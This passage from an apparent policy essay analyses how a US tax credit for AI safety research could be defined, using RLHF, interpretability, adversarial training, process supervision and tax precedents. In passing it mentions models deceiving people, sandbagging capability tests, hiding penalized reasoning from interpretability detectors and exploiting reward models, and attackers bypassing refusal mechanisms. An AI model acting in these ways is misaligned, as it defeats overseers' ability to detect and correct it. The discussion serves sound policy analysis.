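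Narrow entries also have drawbacks. Each one covers less, so officials must write more of them and will miss more new ideas. The work they cover can also become routine. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to test its models for flattery before release, so a credit for designing such tests might now pay for work the company has already committed to.

### Deciding when a method is standard

Removing methods from the list once they become standard practice would end the payments for RLHF training, if someone could decide when a method had become standard. Haykel does not explain how the agencies running ARI's credit would remove methods from its list. The Treasury should probably make the final decision, because it concerns public money. Its staff would need technical advice, which NIST could give in a published annual finding.

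Developers know best which practices have become standard, but they would also lose the most by admitting it. Officials should take evidence from them without giving them a vote. Sources that outsiders turn to for neutral advice may also have company funding. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists Amazon among the project's backers. This does not show that Amazon influenced the research agenda, but a large company would gain far more from having its work on a tax list than on a list of research topics.

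The most direct evidence that a method is standard is that companies use it on the models they sell. The Treasury might call a method standard when most developers of general-purpose chatbots use it for their commercial models. RLHF would not have met that test in January 2022, when OpenAI had just made InstructGPT its default, but would have met it during 2023. Since the largest American developers no longer publish full details of their training, the government would have to require companies claiming the credit to disclose their methods in confidence.

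Wide use alone does not show that developers would keep using a method without the credit, because they might be using it only to claim the credit. Officials should also check whether developers that cannot claim the credit use the method, and how much claimants spent on it before it was listed. This evidence is strong for RLHF, since Meta relied on it for Llama 2 and DeepSeek trained on human preferences in China, both without an American safety credit. Developers would therefore be unlikely to abandon RLHF if it were removed from a list.

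Counting research papers would be a poorer guide. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues rated a problem as least neglected if it was among the ten most researched topics at leading conferences. Only robustness to adversarial attack received that rating, and they added that defences against unforeseen kinds of attack were still fairly neglected. The number of papers about a method also doesn't show whether companies use it, because researchers can write hundreds of papers about a method no company uses, and companies can stop publishing about a method they use routinely.

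The Treasury should then remove only the routine use of a method from the list. If it removed all RLHF work, the developer training its commercial assistant would lose the credit, but so would a small company testing a new way to catch raters' mistakes.

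## Interpretability, adversarial training and process supervision

RLHF may not be typical of safety research, because it became so important to selling chatbots. A safety credit would probably also name interpretability, adversarial training (training a model on inputs designed to fool it) and process supervision, which rewards each step of a model's reasoning instead of only the final answer. Researchers have used all three to improve ordinary performance, though not in every case and with less commercial effect than RLHF.

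### Induction heads and the H3 model

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to reverse engineer the computations inside a trained model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that people need to understand what happens inside AI models much better, because training could produce a model that deceives them, and they may not be able to detect this from its behaviour alone.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic also gave safety as their reason for the work in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). They studied transformers, the design behind most large language models, which use a mechanism called attention to draw on earlier text. They focused on induction heads, components that continue repeated patterns. When a model reads "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", one part of it tags each word with the word before it. The induction head then finds the word tagged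 with "cat", which is "sat", and makes "sat" more likely to come next.

Olsson and colleagues suspected that induction heads explain most in-context learning, a model's ability to predict text better as it reads more of it. They examined 34 models over the course of training and ran more than 50,000 tests, disabling a single head in each. In-context learning improved sharply at the point in training when induction heads formed. In small models, disabling the heads greatly reduced it. For large models they had mostly correlations, and they called their evidence preliminary and indirect.

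Nine months later, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), a group based mainly at Stanford, used these findings to build a better language model in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*. They wanted an alternative to attention that needed less computation, because the computation attention requires grows with the square of the text's length. State space models, which carry a running summary of the text forward, require computation that grows almost in proportion to length, but they were worse at predicting language.

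To find out why, Fu and colleagues gave small models two artificial tasks. In one, the model had to recall which symbol had followed a special marker. In the other, associative recall, it had to look up the value paired with a letter, so after "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a" the right answer is 2. They credited Olsson and colleagues with inspiring the tasks, although they took associative recall from a 2016 paper. Existing state space models did badly, so Fu and colleagues designed a new layer, H3, that could remember symbols and compare them across a text.

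The table gives their results. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts real text, so lower is better.

| Design | Induction head task | Associative recall | Perplexity | Perplexity with two attention layers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4D (older state space model) | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 | Not reported |
| Gated State Spaces (older state space model) | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 | 19.6 |
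| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 20.6 | Does not apply |

On its own, H3 closed 3.0 of the 3.4 perplexity points between the better of the older designs and the transformer, which suggests that the tasks helped a great deal. But H3 beat the transformer only after Fu and colleagues added two attention layers. Gated State Spaces, which had done badly on both tasks, also beat the transformer when given two attention layers, and it was then only 0.2 points behind H3. The tasks were also an imperfect guide to performance on real text, since S4D did better than Gated State Spaces on both but had worse perplexity.

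H3 had other sources. Fu and colleagues took its way of comparing symbols from linear attention, an earlier method, and wrote a separate algorithm, FlashConv, to make state space models run faster on modern chips. The interpretability research helped them diagnose what the older models lacked. *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), a survey of state space models, credits H3 with first closing most of the gap with attention. It also describes FlashConv, which did not draw on the induction heads research, as a direct precursor of later techniques for running these models efficiently.

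Under a purpose test, Olsson and colleagues' research would probably qualify for the credit, even if safety had to be the dominant aim, and Fu and colleagues' work on a more competitive language model probably would not. The sample activity list would give much the same result. It covers research into how a model's computations produce its outputs, whereas Fu and colleagues mostly tested what small models could do and then built a new one. Neither rule would prevent the spillover, because it happened after publication and in another organization. ARI's publication requirement would make such spillover more likely.

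### The argument over interpretability and capabilities

Some people who worry about advanced AI had long suspected that interpretability research might speed it up. The LessWrong post *Interpretability externalities case study* presented H3 as a real example of a worry that had been mostly theoretical. One commenter argued that discoveries about how models work will mostly serve capabilities research, because it is easier than alignment and more people do it. Another replied that this does not follow, because one more way to make models more capable may add little if there are already many, while a single workable approach to alignment could be very valuable.

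A third commenter knew of no real capability advance from interpretability that had lasted as models grew, but added that few advances of any kind last, so each failure is weak evidence about interpretability, and that a single success could have a large effect. A commenter on another LessWrong post, *A rocket interpretability analogy*, also thought that nobody had yet used interpretability to make a major capability advance that would not have happened otherwise, and warned against treating the paper that introduces a technique as proof that the technique works.

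Christopher Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, sees many more successes. Potts, who works in the field, cites a 2013 method for explaining image classifiers, which its inventors used to build a better classifier, as well as H3 and later improvements to image models. He also counts research on how transformers track word order, which helped developers extend the length of text a model can handle. The commenters were mostly discussing attempts to reverse engineer models, so part of the disagreement is about what interpretability includes. A tax authority would face the same question, and a definition as broad as Potts's would extend the credit to much ordinary model development.

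Potts is less impressed by interpretability's record on safety. He points out that OpenAI noticed GPT-4o's flattery from its behaviour and fixed it by changing the model's training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody traced the problem to particular parts of the network. He still recommends long-term investment in interpretability because he expects behavioural tests to become inadequate as the stakes rise.

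Some interpretability research has no known commercial use. Researchers have studied Othello-GPT, a small model trained on moves from the board game Othello, to see how it represents the board. According to a commenter on the H3 post, recalling private correspondence, this work inspired a method of steering language models by adjusting their internal activity. The commenter considered the method an alignment technique. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists the question of how to detect models that deliberately do badly on capability tests, which has no obvious customer either. But it also lists the question of how interpretability could help people draw out more of a model's abilities, which customers might well pay for.

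One proposal in the LessWrong discussion was to focus interpretability research on models' values, so that any use of the results would be more likely to help alignment. A list of activities for the tax credit could follow this proposal by crediting only interpretability research into deception or values. Others objected that broader research is more likely to help with problems nobody has thought to target. The study of induction heads was broad in this sense, and a narrow entry on the list might have excluded it.

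### Interpretability for sale

By 2026 interpretability had become a business. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, had well-known corporate customers and had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to *Don't Fight Backprop*, The Cognitive Revolution's introduction to an interview with two Goodfire researchers. Investors evidently expect the tools to be useful, but the valuation doesn't measure how much they improve a model.

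Goodfire's *On optimism for interpretability* argues that better debugging tools might have helped OpenAI trace its expert testers' doubts about GPT-4o to specific changes in behaviour before the release. This use is plausible and has both safety and commercial value, but the example is hypothetical and comes from a company with a product to sell.

Goodfire's *Intentional design* goes further and proposes using interpretability during training. Developers would predict what a model will learn from a piece of data, then intervene to change what it learns. *Goodfire and training on interpretability*, a LessWrong post from February 2026, explains why this alarms some safety researchers. If developers penalize bad reasoning they detect inside a model, the model may learn to do the same reasoning in a form the detector misses. Goodfire's method selects which parts of a training update to apply,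 and the post leaves open whether that avoids the problem. If it does not, commercial use of the method could make interpretability less reliable as a safety tool.

If the invented developer spent $5 million of its $15 million interpretability budget finding out why its assistant wrote clumsy emails, it could claim $1.25 million for that work under the sample list. The work would fail a dominant-purpose test, but the developer could more easily defend a claim for the same tools and staff if it used them to study why the assistant flattered users.

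Commercial use of interpretability is still uneven. The position paper *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) discusses barriers to the field's real-world impact and recommends that researchers show what their explanations let people do. A tax authority that required the same evidence would favour work with immediate uses, which companies have the most reason to fund without a credit.

The research can also help people who want to misuse a model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that a published account of how a model refuses dangerous requests could help attackers write requests that bypass the mechanism. It argues that the research should therefore be used with care, but not restricted.

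### Adversarial training and ImageNet

Changes to a photograph that are too small for a person to notice can make an image classifier mislabel it. Someone could exploit this weakness to get past a security system, so researchers developed adversarial training as a defence. During training, the computer searches for small changes that cause the largest errors, then trains the model to label the altered images correctly. A common version also includes the original images:

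> minimize the average of [ L(θ, x, y) + max L(θ, x + ε, y) ]

Here x is an image, y is its correct label, θ stands for the model's parameters and L is the error. The maximum is over every permitted change ε, and training adjusts θ to reduce the average.

The defence usually made models worse at recognizing ordinary images. In earlier studies, accuracy had fallen by about 10% on one standard set of images and about 15% on ImageNet, a much larger set. Some researchers had argued that such a loss was unavoidable.

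In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (2019), Xie, Tan and colleagues at Google and Johns Hopkins University tried to raise a network's accuracy on ordinary images by also training it on images altered to fool it. They suspected that such training can lower this accuracy because of batch normalization, a step that rescales a network's signals by their average and spread. Altered and ordinary images have different averages, so mixing them gives figures that suit neither. Their method, AdvProp, keeps separate figures for the two groups during training and discards those for altered images afterwards.

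The table shows accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs for models of two families, ResNet and the newer EfficientNet.

| Model | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | AdvProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 73.5% | 77.1% |
| ResNet-152 | 79.0% | 77.0% | 79.8% |
| ResNet-200 | 79.3% | 77.9% | 80.1% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 84.5% | 85.1% | 85.2% |

AdvProp also raised the accuracy of a still larger model, EfficientNet-B8, from 84.8% to 85.5%, then the best result on ImageNet without extra training data. That beat a model with more than nine times as many parameters, trained partly on 3.5 billion Instagram photographs. For EfficientNet-B7, the gain of 0.7 points removed about one error in 22.

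Without the separate figures, EfficientNet-B7 still got nearly all of its gain from adversarial training. Xie and colleagues attributed this to the model's size and design and to their weaker attacks, which changed each pixel's brightness by at most 4 levels, compared with up to 16 in earlier studies. The gain also depended on how they trained the models. When they trained EfficientNet-B3 only on altered images, its accuracy fell from 81.7% to 78.2%. *Fast AdvProp* (2022), which tried to reduce AdvProp's extra computing, describes a setting in which a model did much worse than one with ordinary training.

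AdvProp would not qualify for the credit under a purpose test, because Xie and colleagues wrote that they were not focusing on defence. It would probably qualify under the sample activity list, which covers "searches for inputs that make a model fail or misbehave", because it runs such a search for every batch of training images. A company could therefore receive the credit for using AdvProp to make a photo-sorting product more accurate.

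The purpose test gives a less clear answer when a company can argue that its work improves safety. AdvProp made EfficientNet-B7 better at recognizing deliberately degraded photographs, cutting a standard measure of its errors from 59.4% to 52.9%. A maker of self-driving cars could reasonably call that a safety improvement, even if it mainly wanted to make a car that customers would buy.

### Process supervision and mathematics

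A model can reach the right answer to a mathematics problem by faulty reasoning. If developers reward only the answer, they reward the faulty reasoning too. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) tried judging the steps instead.

People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions written by a model. The researchers then trained a reward model to estimate the probability that each step was correct, and multiplied the probabilities to score the solution. A single doubtful step can therefore greatly lower the score of an otherwise strong solution. A solution with steps rated 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 scores about 0.41, while one with three steps rated 0.8 each scores about 0.51.

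To test the reward model, the researchers had a version of GPT-4 write many solutions to each problem and picked the one with the highest score. The chosen solution was correct for 78.2% of 500 problems from MATH, a difficult test. On exam questions published after the training data was compiled, the reward model that judged steps picked the right answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained only on final answers and 61.3% for choosing the most common answer. The two reward models were trained on different sets of solutions, so the comparison is imperfect, but judging steps also did better in smaller experiments that used identical sets.

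Lightman and colleagues argued that process supervision is safer because it directly rewards reasoning that people endorse, whereas a model rewarded for results might learn to exploit the reward. Process supervision also improved performance, which they called a "negative alignment tax", and they hoped this would encourage developers to adopt it. The capability gain was therefore part of the safety argument, as it was for InstructGPT.

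This gain in accuracy does not always appear. Lightman and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Uesato, Irving and others in which supervising steps gave about the same final accuracy on grade-school mathematics as supervising answers. Supervising steps still had a safety benefit, because it reduced faulty reasoning. Lightman and colleagues attributed the difference between the two studies' results mainly to their own much larger number of labels.

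Other researchers adopted the method to improve performance, as the title of *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) shows. Human labels are expensive, so later methods often score a step by how frequently solutions that continue from it reach the right answer. *LeanPRM* (2026) instead trains its reward model on labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. These changes make the method cheaper but weaken part of the original safety argument, because people no longer approve each step.

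Process supervision's link to later reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, is less direct than its mathematics scores might suggest. Lightman and colleagues used their reward model only to choose among finished solutions. They did not train the model that wrote those solutions by reinforcement learning, though they called this a natural next step. DeepSeek later trained R1 mainly by checking final answers, which is closer to the method that process supervision had beaten. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) gives one reason to prefer such checks: a reward model that judges steps is itself a trained model, so another model can learn to exploit its mistakes. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites evidence that these reward models usually fail on problems harder than the standard tests. Outsiders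 cannot easily judge how much OpenAI's own reasoning models drew on the research.

Under a purpose test, the result would depend largely on what "reliable" means. Lightman and colleagues began with models' logical mistakes and listed advantages for alignment among their reasons for supervising steps. Both safety researchers and customers want fewer mistakes, so the project would pass if safety could be one aim among several. If safety had to be the main aim, an examiner would need internal records to decide. The sample activity list does not mention process supervision, but it might cover the part of the project in which the researchers looked for wrong solutions that their reward model scored highly and had people label them. An entry for all process supervision would have covered both this research and later work done only to raise scores.

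### What predicts a spillover

Safety techniques other than RLHF have therefore improved products too, though RLHF's commercial effect was unusually large. The kind of safety activity does not reliably predict whether it will also improve products. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on every ResNet that Xie and colleagues tested but raised it on a large EfficientNet. Process supervision improved final answers in one study but made little difference in another.

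Success at the safety goal does not reliably predict whether the work will improve a model's performance either. Adversarial training can make a model much harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary images. Fu and colleagues got useful test tasks from a hypothesis about induction heads that its proponents had not established for large models. If Potts is right, interpretability as a whole has improved models several times but has not yet produced a clear success in safety.

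A more useful test is whether the research improves something customers already want. Customers want correct answers and assistants that follow instructions, so process supervision and RLHF had commercial value as soon as they worked well. Knowing how an induction head works has little commercial value until somebody builds something with it, which may never happen. An examiner could apply this test before a project starts, but would sometimes get the wrong answer. For example, anyone who had seen only the early results of adversarial training would have expected it to make image classifiers worse.

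These cases cannot show how common spillovers are, because H3 and AdvProp attracted attention for their performance gains. Safety research that never improved a product is much less likely to have a paper about its commercial effects.

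## Pollution equipment, orphan drugs and the Dutch energy list

Governments have long used tax breaks to fund work that helps the public and sometimes the company too. In the United States, a factory can deduct the cost of pollution-control equipment early, unless the equipment also significantly raises output or lowers running costs. Drug companies can claim a credit for testing treatments for rare diseases, and they keep it even if a treatment later sells well. The Dutch government subsidizes energy-saving equipment on a list it revises every year. These three rules would have led to quite different outcomes for RLHF.

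### Fast write-offs for pollution equipment

A company normally deducts the cost of a machine over the years it expects to use it. The U.S. Code's *Internal Revenue Code § 169* lets it deduct the cost of certified pollution equipment over 60 months instead. It pays less tax in the early years and more later, which the Commonwealth of Massachusetts' *Five-Year Amortization of Pollution Control Facilities* compares to an interest-free loan.

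Suppose a company buys a $10 million scrubber, which washes pollutants out of waste gas, and would otherwise deduct the cost evenly over 15 years. At a tax rate of 21% and 5% interest, deducting it over five years instead is worth about $365,000, or 3.7% of the price. Companies therefore gain much less from stretching this definition than from stretching the definition in a 25% credit.

The equipment must generally serve a plant that was operating before 1976, but in 2005 Congress extended the write-off to newer coal-fired plants, whose owners spread it over 84 months. A state agency certifies that the equipment conforms to the state's pollution program. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then certifies that it complies with federal rules and furthers the aims of federal pollution law.

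Equipment that passes these checks can still fail on commercial grounds. It must not significantly raise the plant's output or capacity, lengthen its useful life, cut its total operating costs or change the nature of the production process. EPA's *Appendix A to Part 20—Guidelines for Certification* treats an increase, reduction or extension as significant if it is more than 5%.

Congress added this exclusion in 1976, in the same act that extended the write-off, which had covered only equipment that removes, alters, stores or disposes of pollution, to equipment that prevents it. A filter at the top of a chimney rarely helps a factory sell more, but equipment that prevents pollution is often part of the production process, where it may also save fuel or raise output. In AI, a separate filter that blocks a chatbot's dangerous answers resembles the chimney filter, while RLHF is closer to the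 preventive equipment because it changes the model that produces the answers.

### What EPA accepts

EPA combines a purpose test with a test of what the equipment does. A company must install the device to control pollution, and the device must remove, alter, destroy, store or dispose of pollutants, or prevent pollution by removing potential pollutants during production. EPA's guidelines also list about a dozen kinds of air and water equipment that normally qualify, such as scrubbers, cloth filters and vapor recovery systems. Companies can therefore predict whether common equipment will qualify, and they can still apply for equipment that isn't listed.

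The requirement about function excludes some of the most effective ways to reduce pollution. If a foundry replaces a dirty iron furnace with a much cleaner electric one, the new furnace does not qualify, because it avoids pollution rather than removing it. A foundry that cared only about the write-off would keep the dirty furnace and add a filter. If a copper company installs a new smelting furnace with an acid plant to control its emissions, only the acid plant qualifies, because the furnace's purpose is to produce copper.

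A safety credit with the same requirement would favour additions to existing models over safer ways of building them. A developer could claim for a filter that catches dangerous answers, but probably not for a new training method that made such answers rare from the start. RLHF is hard to classify because it reduces unwanted behaviour in an existing model, as a treatment device reduces pollution from an existing plant, but it also makes the product that customers buy.

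EPA also refuses instruments that a company uses only to learn when the surrounding air has become too dirty, because they do not remove any pollution, but it accepts instruments that form part of an eligible system. Applied literally to AI, this rule would exclude much of the safety research that the American proposals are meant to support, since interpretability and adversarial testing mostly find dangers that others must then remove. Lawmakers could borrow the commercial exclusion from section 169 but would have to leave out the requirement about function.

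Another of EPA's conditions would be easier to adapt to AI. Equipment qualifies only if its purpose is to improve the air or water outside the plant, so a company cannot use the write-off for equipment that protects its own employees. The equivalent for AI might be a credit for protecting people other than the developer's customers. Training a chatbot not to help someone make a weapon would qualify, but training it to stop flattering its users might not, since users can switch to a competitor. This rule would exclude work on some serious harms, because people do not always recognize when a chatbot is bad for them.

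Equipment can have functions besides controlling pollution, but a building must be used only for pollution control. EPA explains that a stricter rule might lead companies to install less efficient single-purpose equipment. Applicants must state and justify the share of the cost that belongs to pollution control, and EPA tells the Treasury if the share looks wrong.

EPA gives an example of equipment that serves both an old plant, which is eligible, and a new one, which is not. If the old plant can produce 80 units of waste and the equipment can treat 150, then 80/150 of the cost, or 53%, qualifies. An engineer can measure both quantities, but an AI developer has no comparable measure for dividing its RLHF costs between eligible and ineligible work.

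### RLHF and the 5% limit

The commercial exclusion would probably not have disqualified the RLHF experiments of 2017. OpenAI had no commercial product whose sales the experiments could raise, and a simulated robot doing backflips had no obvious effect on Google's sales. But this assumes that a safety credit would treat sales as the equivalent of a factory's output. If it treated the abilities of AI systems as the equivalent instead, the experiments might well have been excluded, since Christiano and colleagues wanted to extend reinforcement learning to tasks it could not yet handle.

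By 2023, training a commercial chatbot would fail on either measure. People had preferred an InstructGPT model with less than 1% of GPT-3's parameters to GPT-3, and a company that can satisfy its customers with a model that much smaller cuts its computing costs by far more than 5%. The exclusion would therefore save the government the $25 million that the invented developer could claim for its RLHF training under a loose definition.

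The rule works less well for techniques whose commercial effect is smaller or harder to predict. The table applies a 5% limit to research results on process supervision and adversarial training, using accuracy in place of output. It does not consider whether each project had a safety purpose.

| Technique | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it | Relative change | Within the 5% limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
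| Process supervision, exam questions | 63.8% | 72.9% | +14.3% | No |
| Ordinary adversarial training, ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 73.5% | −4.2% | Yes |
| AdvProp, ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 77.1% | +0.5% | Yes |
| AdvProp, EfficientNet-B7 | 84.5% | 85.2% | +0.8% | Yes |

Process supervision would lose the credit because it worked so well, although it would have kept the credit in the 2022 study by Uesato, Irving and others, where it hardly changed the final answers. AdvProp would pass easily even though its inventors wanted accuracy, not defence, so the exclusion also needs a purpose test. The percentages also measure test scores rather than commercial value. A 0.8% gain in accuracy might win a company a large contract, while a 14% gain might win it nothing.

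Refusing the credit to process supervision is defensible. If a technique improves a product that much, its developer will probably pay for it anyway, and the government can spend the money on work that has no customers. The exclusion does harm when the commercial gain is large enough to exceed the limit but too small to cover the cost of the research.

The invented developer's research into its raters' mistakes could fall into this gap. The credit leads the developer to spend an extra $8 million on that research. Suppose the extra work would improve the assistant enough to add $7 million to later profits. Without a credit, the developer would lose $1 million on the work and would not do it, but with a $2 million credit it would gain $1 million. If the improvement also took the assistant's output past the 5% limit, the exclusion would remove the credit, and the developer would not do the extra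 work.

A limit of this kind also affects how researchers work. Under a 5% limit, Ouyang and colleagues could have restored all the ability their model lost through RLHF and kept the credit. But they would have had a tax reason to stop there, even though a technique that also improves the product spreads more quickly.

According to FindLaw's copy of the application rules, a company must estimate the 5% itself and supply the equipment's cost, useful life and likely profits. EPA expects some designs to fail almost automatically, such as a type of boiler that burns fuel more cleanly but is also the main machine in the plant. If an EPA regional office disagrees with a company about the 5%, it still certifies equipment that is otherwise eligible and leaves the decision about the 5% to the Treasury. A safety credit could likewise have technical staff judge what a project does and leave the assessment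 of its earnings to tax officials.

### Reducing the subsidy instead of refusing it

Section 169 has a second commercial rule, which is more gradual. Some pollution equipment recovers material that a company can sell. The filters in a factory that makes carbon black, a fine powder used in tires, collect the product itself. EPA does not certify equipment to the extent that such profits will pay for it over its useful life. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Amortizable basis* (2014) turns this into a formula, which in the simplest case is:

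> eligible cost = cost × (1 − expected profits / cost)

In the regulation's example, a company spends $400,000 on equipment and expects $80,000 in profits from the waste it will recover over 20 years. The formula removes a fifth of the cost that would otherwise be eligible. (The company in the example loses more for other reasons, such as having started construction before the law took effect.)

For a safety credit, this approach would avoid the sudden loss at 5%. If the invented developer expected to earn back $5 million of the $20 million it spends on rater research, it could claim the credit on the remaining $15 million and would receive $3.75 million instead of $5 million. It would have no reason to hold back an improvement that was about to cross a threshold, but it would have a reason to understate its expected profits.

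The company estimates the profits once, when it chooses the write-off. The Treasury does not redo the calculation if the price of the recovered material changes or something else unexpected happens. Under the same rule, a developer that claimed for RLHF in 2017 would have estimated profits of about zero, and the success of ChatGPT five years later would not have reduced its claim. That seems fair to the researchers and makes the subsidy predictable, but the public pays part of the cost of some very profitable discoveries.

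The profit rule would need a wider definition of profit to be of much use for AI. EPA counts income that comes from the equipment itself, such as sales of recovered material or fees for treating waste. It does not count money that a company recovers through its general revenues, since otherwise "no profitable firm would ever be eligible". A chatbot developer recovers the cost of RLHF through subscriptions, which are general revenues, and does not charge separately for polite or accurate answers. A literal copy of the rule would therefore leave nearly all its RLHF spending eligible.

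The Treasury also doesn't count savings from reusing recovered material in the company's own plant as profits, though large savings can exceed the 5% limit on operating costs. A safety credit would have to rely on a similar limit or ask companies to estimate how much each project would add to sales. Managers make such estimates when they approve budgets, but an examiner would find them hard to check.

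### How a drug becomes an orphan

American law treats commercial success more generously when a company tests a drug for a rare disease. Companies had neglected these "orphan drugs" because too few patients would buy them, so Congress created a tax credit for the trials in the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which Arbel treats as a blueprint for a safety credit.

The U.S. Code's *Clinical testing expenses for certain drugs for rare diseases or conditions* now sets the credit at 25% of qualifying costs. A disease counts as rare if it affects fewer than 200,000 people in the United States. A more common disease can also qualify if the company cannot reasonably expect to recover the cost of the drug from American sales.

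The original act of 1983 covered only drugs that were expected to lose money. Companies found this difficult to prove in advance, so Congress added the threshold of 200,000 patients in 1984, and companies have rarely relied on expected losses since. Lawmakers who want to credit only unprofitable safety research would face the same difficulty, but they would have no convenient number to use instead, because nobody can count the people a piece of alignment research will protect as doctors can count patients with a disease.

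A company must apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to have its drug designated for a rare disease. The credit covers only human trials conducted after the designation and before the FDA approves the drug (IRS 1997). Trials that a government or another company has paid for do not count. The trials must also concern the rare disease, so a company cannot claim for testing the same drug on a common one.

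Both conditions for rarity are assessed as of the date of designation, according to the IRS's *Form 8820 Orphan Drug Credit*. If the number of patients later rises above 200,000, or a drug that looked unprofitable finds a large market, the company's earlier claims stand. The company therefore has more certainty than a developer would have under Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's safety credit, which would require the developer to repay its tax benefits after a serious failure.

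### The cut from 50% to 25%

Congress had to keep renewing the credit until it made the credit permanent in 1997, according to an FDA account of the law. The 2017 tax reform cut the rate from 50% to 25%.

A company cannot claim the full credit and also deduct all of the same costs. If it spends $100 on trials and takes a $25 credit, it can deduct only the other $75. The lost deduction costs it $5.25 in tax at the 21% rate, which leaves a net benefit of $19.75. The form introduced for the new rate in the IRS's *Orphan Drug Credit* (2018) lets companies choose a 19.75% credit and keep the whole deduction, which gives the same net benefit.

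The change made trials more expensive for drug companies. Before 2018, when the corporate tax rate was 35%, $100 of trials earned a $50 credit, and deducting the remaining $50 saved another $17.50, so the company's own cost was $32.50. At today's rates the same trials cost it $59.25, partly because deductions now save less tax.

The proposed rate for the safety credit is also 25%. If Congress applied the same rule to deductions, the invented developer's $8.75 million credit for interpretability and rater research would be worth about $6.9 million. The developer would presumably add less research than it would for the full amount.

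### More trials and some very large sellers

Arbel writes that the FDA approved hundreds of orphan drugs in the decades after the act. That total includes drugs that companies would have developed anyway, so it alone is weak evidence of the credit's effect.

*Market Incentives and Pharmaceutical Innovation* (Yin 2008) provides better evidence, from the number of new trials companies started for a large set of rare diseases. The act led to a significant and lasting increase in trials for the more common of these diseases, but had a much more limited effect for the rarest, where a drug could earn least. The act also gave companies seven years of protection from competitors, so it is hard to say how much of the increase came from the tax credit.

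If safety research follows the same pattern, a 25% credit will do most for projects that almost pay for themselves. It may do little for work on dangers that no customer asks about, because covering a quarter of the cost does not help much when expected income is close to zero. A commercial exclusion like the one in section 169 could weaken the credit further by ruling out the projects most likely to respond to it.

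Some orphan drugs have earned billions of dollars a year. The FDA designated Revlimid an orphan drug for multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, in 2001, and by 2021 it was bringing in $12.8 billion a year. Its owner did not have to repay any of the credit it had claimed. Humira also has orphan designations and brought in about $21 billion in 2022, but the FDA first approved it for rheumatoid arthritis, which is common. Most of its sales and most of the testing behind it were unrelated to rare diseases.

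Critics see drugs like these as evidence that the subsidy goes to companies that do not need it. The criticism is partly misplaced for Humira, because the credit covers only trials for the rare disease, and a company that already sells a drug to millions might still not run those trials for a few thousand patients. Revlimid is more like RLHF, because the designated use itself became very profitable. But a company deciding whether to pay for a trial does not know which of its drugs will be as profitable as Revlimid, so a threat to take the credit back from successful drugs would weaken the incentive to run trials for all of them.

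A company can also try to divide a common disease into rare ones. If a cancer affects 400,000 people and a quarter of them have a particular mutation, a company might seek a designation for those 100,000 patients. The FDA allows this only if there is a medical reason why the drug would not suit the rest. A chatbot developer could similarly describe parts of its ordinary training as separate safety problems, such as medical advice and insults. Officials would need a test like the FDA's, such as whether the proposed work would differ from the training the developer already does.

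### An orphan designation for RLHF

Suppose a government body could designate neglected problems in AI safety. In 2017 OpenAI might have applied for a designation for training AI systems on goals that nobody can write down as a formula. It could have pointed out that most machine learning researchers thought the approach impractical and that OpenAI had no product to sell. An official would probably have accepted that OpenAI could not expect to recover the cost from customers, and the experiments with robots, stories and summaries would all have qualified for the credit.

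The credit for a drug stops when the FDA approves it, so the equivalent for RLHF should stop when the method reaches the market. OpenAI would have lost it in January 2022 at the latest, when InstructGPT became the default for paying developers. The hypothetical developer would get no credit for training its assistant in 2023, and the government would not have to work out how much of the training was for safety. The developer could still apply for a new designation for its research into raters' mistakes, as a drug company can seek another designation for the same drug.

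Fixing a date is harder for a method than for a drug. A company generally may not sell a new drug in the United States until the FDA approves it, and the approval date is public. RLHF reached OpenAI's customers in stages during 2021 and 2022, when other laboratories had barely begun to use it. A rule could end the credit for each company when it first charges customers for a model trained with the method, but a company might then delay charging or keep its product in trial indefinitely.

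The designation must also come before the spending, which prevents a company from relabelling whichever of last year's projects sound like safety work. But small teams often try an idea before anyone writes an application. A designation would need to be quick and cheap to get, or it would mostly help developers that have government-relations staff.

### The Dutch energy list

The Dutch government has offered an energy investment allowance since 1997. A company that buys eligible equipment can deduct a share of the price from its taxable profit, on top of the normal deductions. In 2025 the share was 40%, and the main corporate tax rate was 25.8%, so the allowance was worth about 10 cents for every euro spent.

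The Netherlands Enterprise Agency publishes a new list of eligible equipment every year. Many entries name a type of equipment and set technical requirements for it, such as a minimum efficiency for a heat pump. Other entries are general and cover equipment that the list does not name, if it saves enough energy for each euro invested. A company with an unusual machine can calculate the saving and claim under a general entry without waiting for the government to learn about the machine.

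Companies can suggest technologies for the next list, and the agency can drop equipment that has become standard or tighten the technical requirements. A company has to report an investment within three months of ordering the equipment, which makes it hard to search old purchases for something that would qualify. The orphan drug credit does much the same by requiring a designation before the trials.

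A Dutch-style list could have named RLHF soon after the 2017 experiments if somebody had proposed it and officials had believed it would work. Officials would probably have kept it on the list until 2022 and dropped it for 2023 or 2024, once every major developer was using it.

General entries would have been more useful in 2017, because they do not depend on officials spotting a new method. They work in the Netherlands because a company can compare the energy that two machines use, but Christiano and colleagues had no comparable figure for the risk their experiments removed. A general entry for AI safety would have to describe a problem in words, such as models exploiting the mistakes of the people who rate them, and an examiner would have to decide whether a research project fitted the description.

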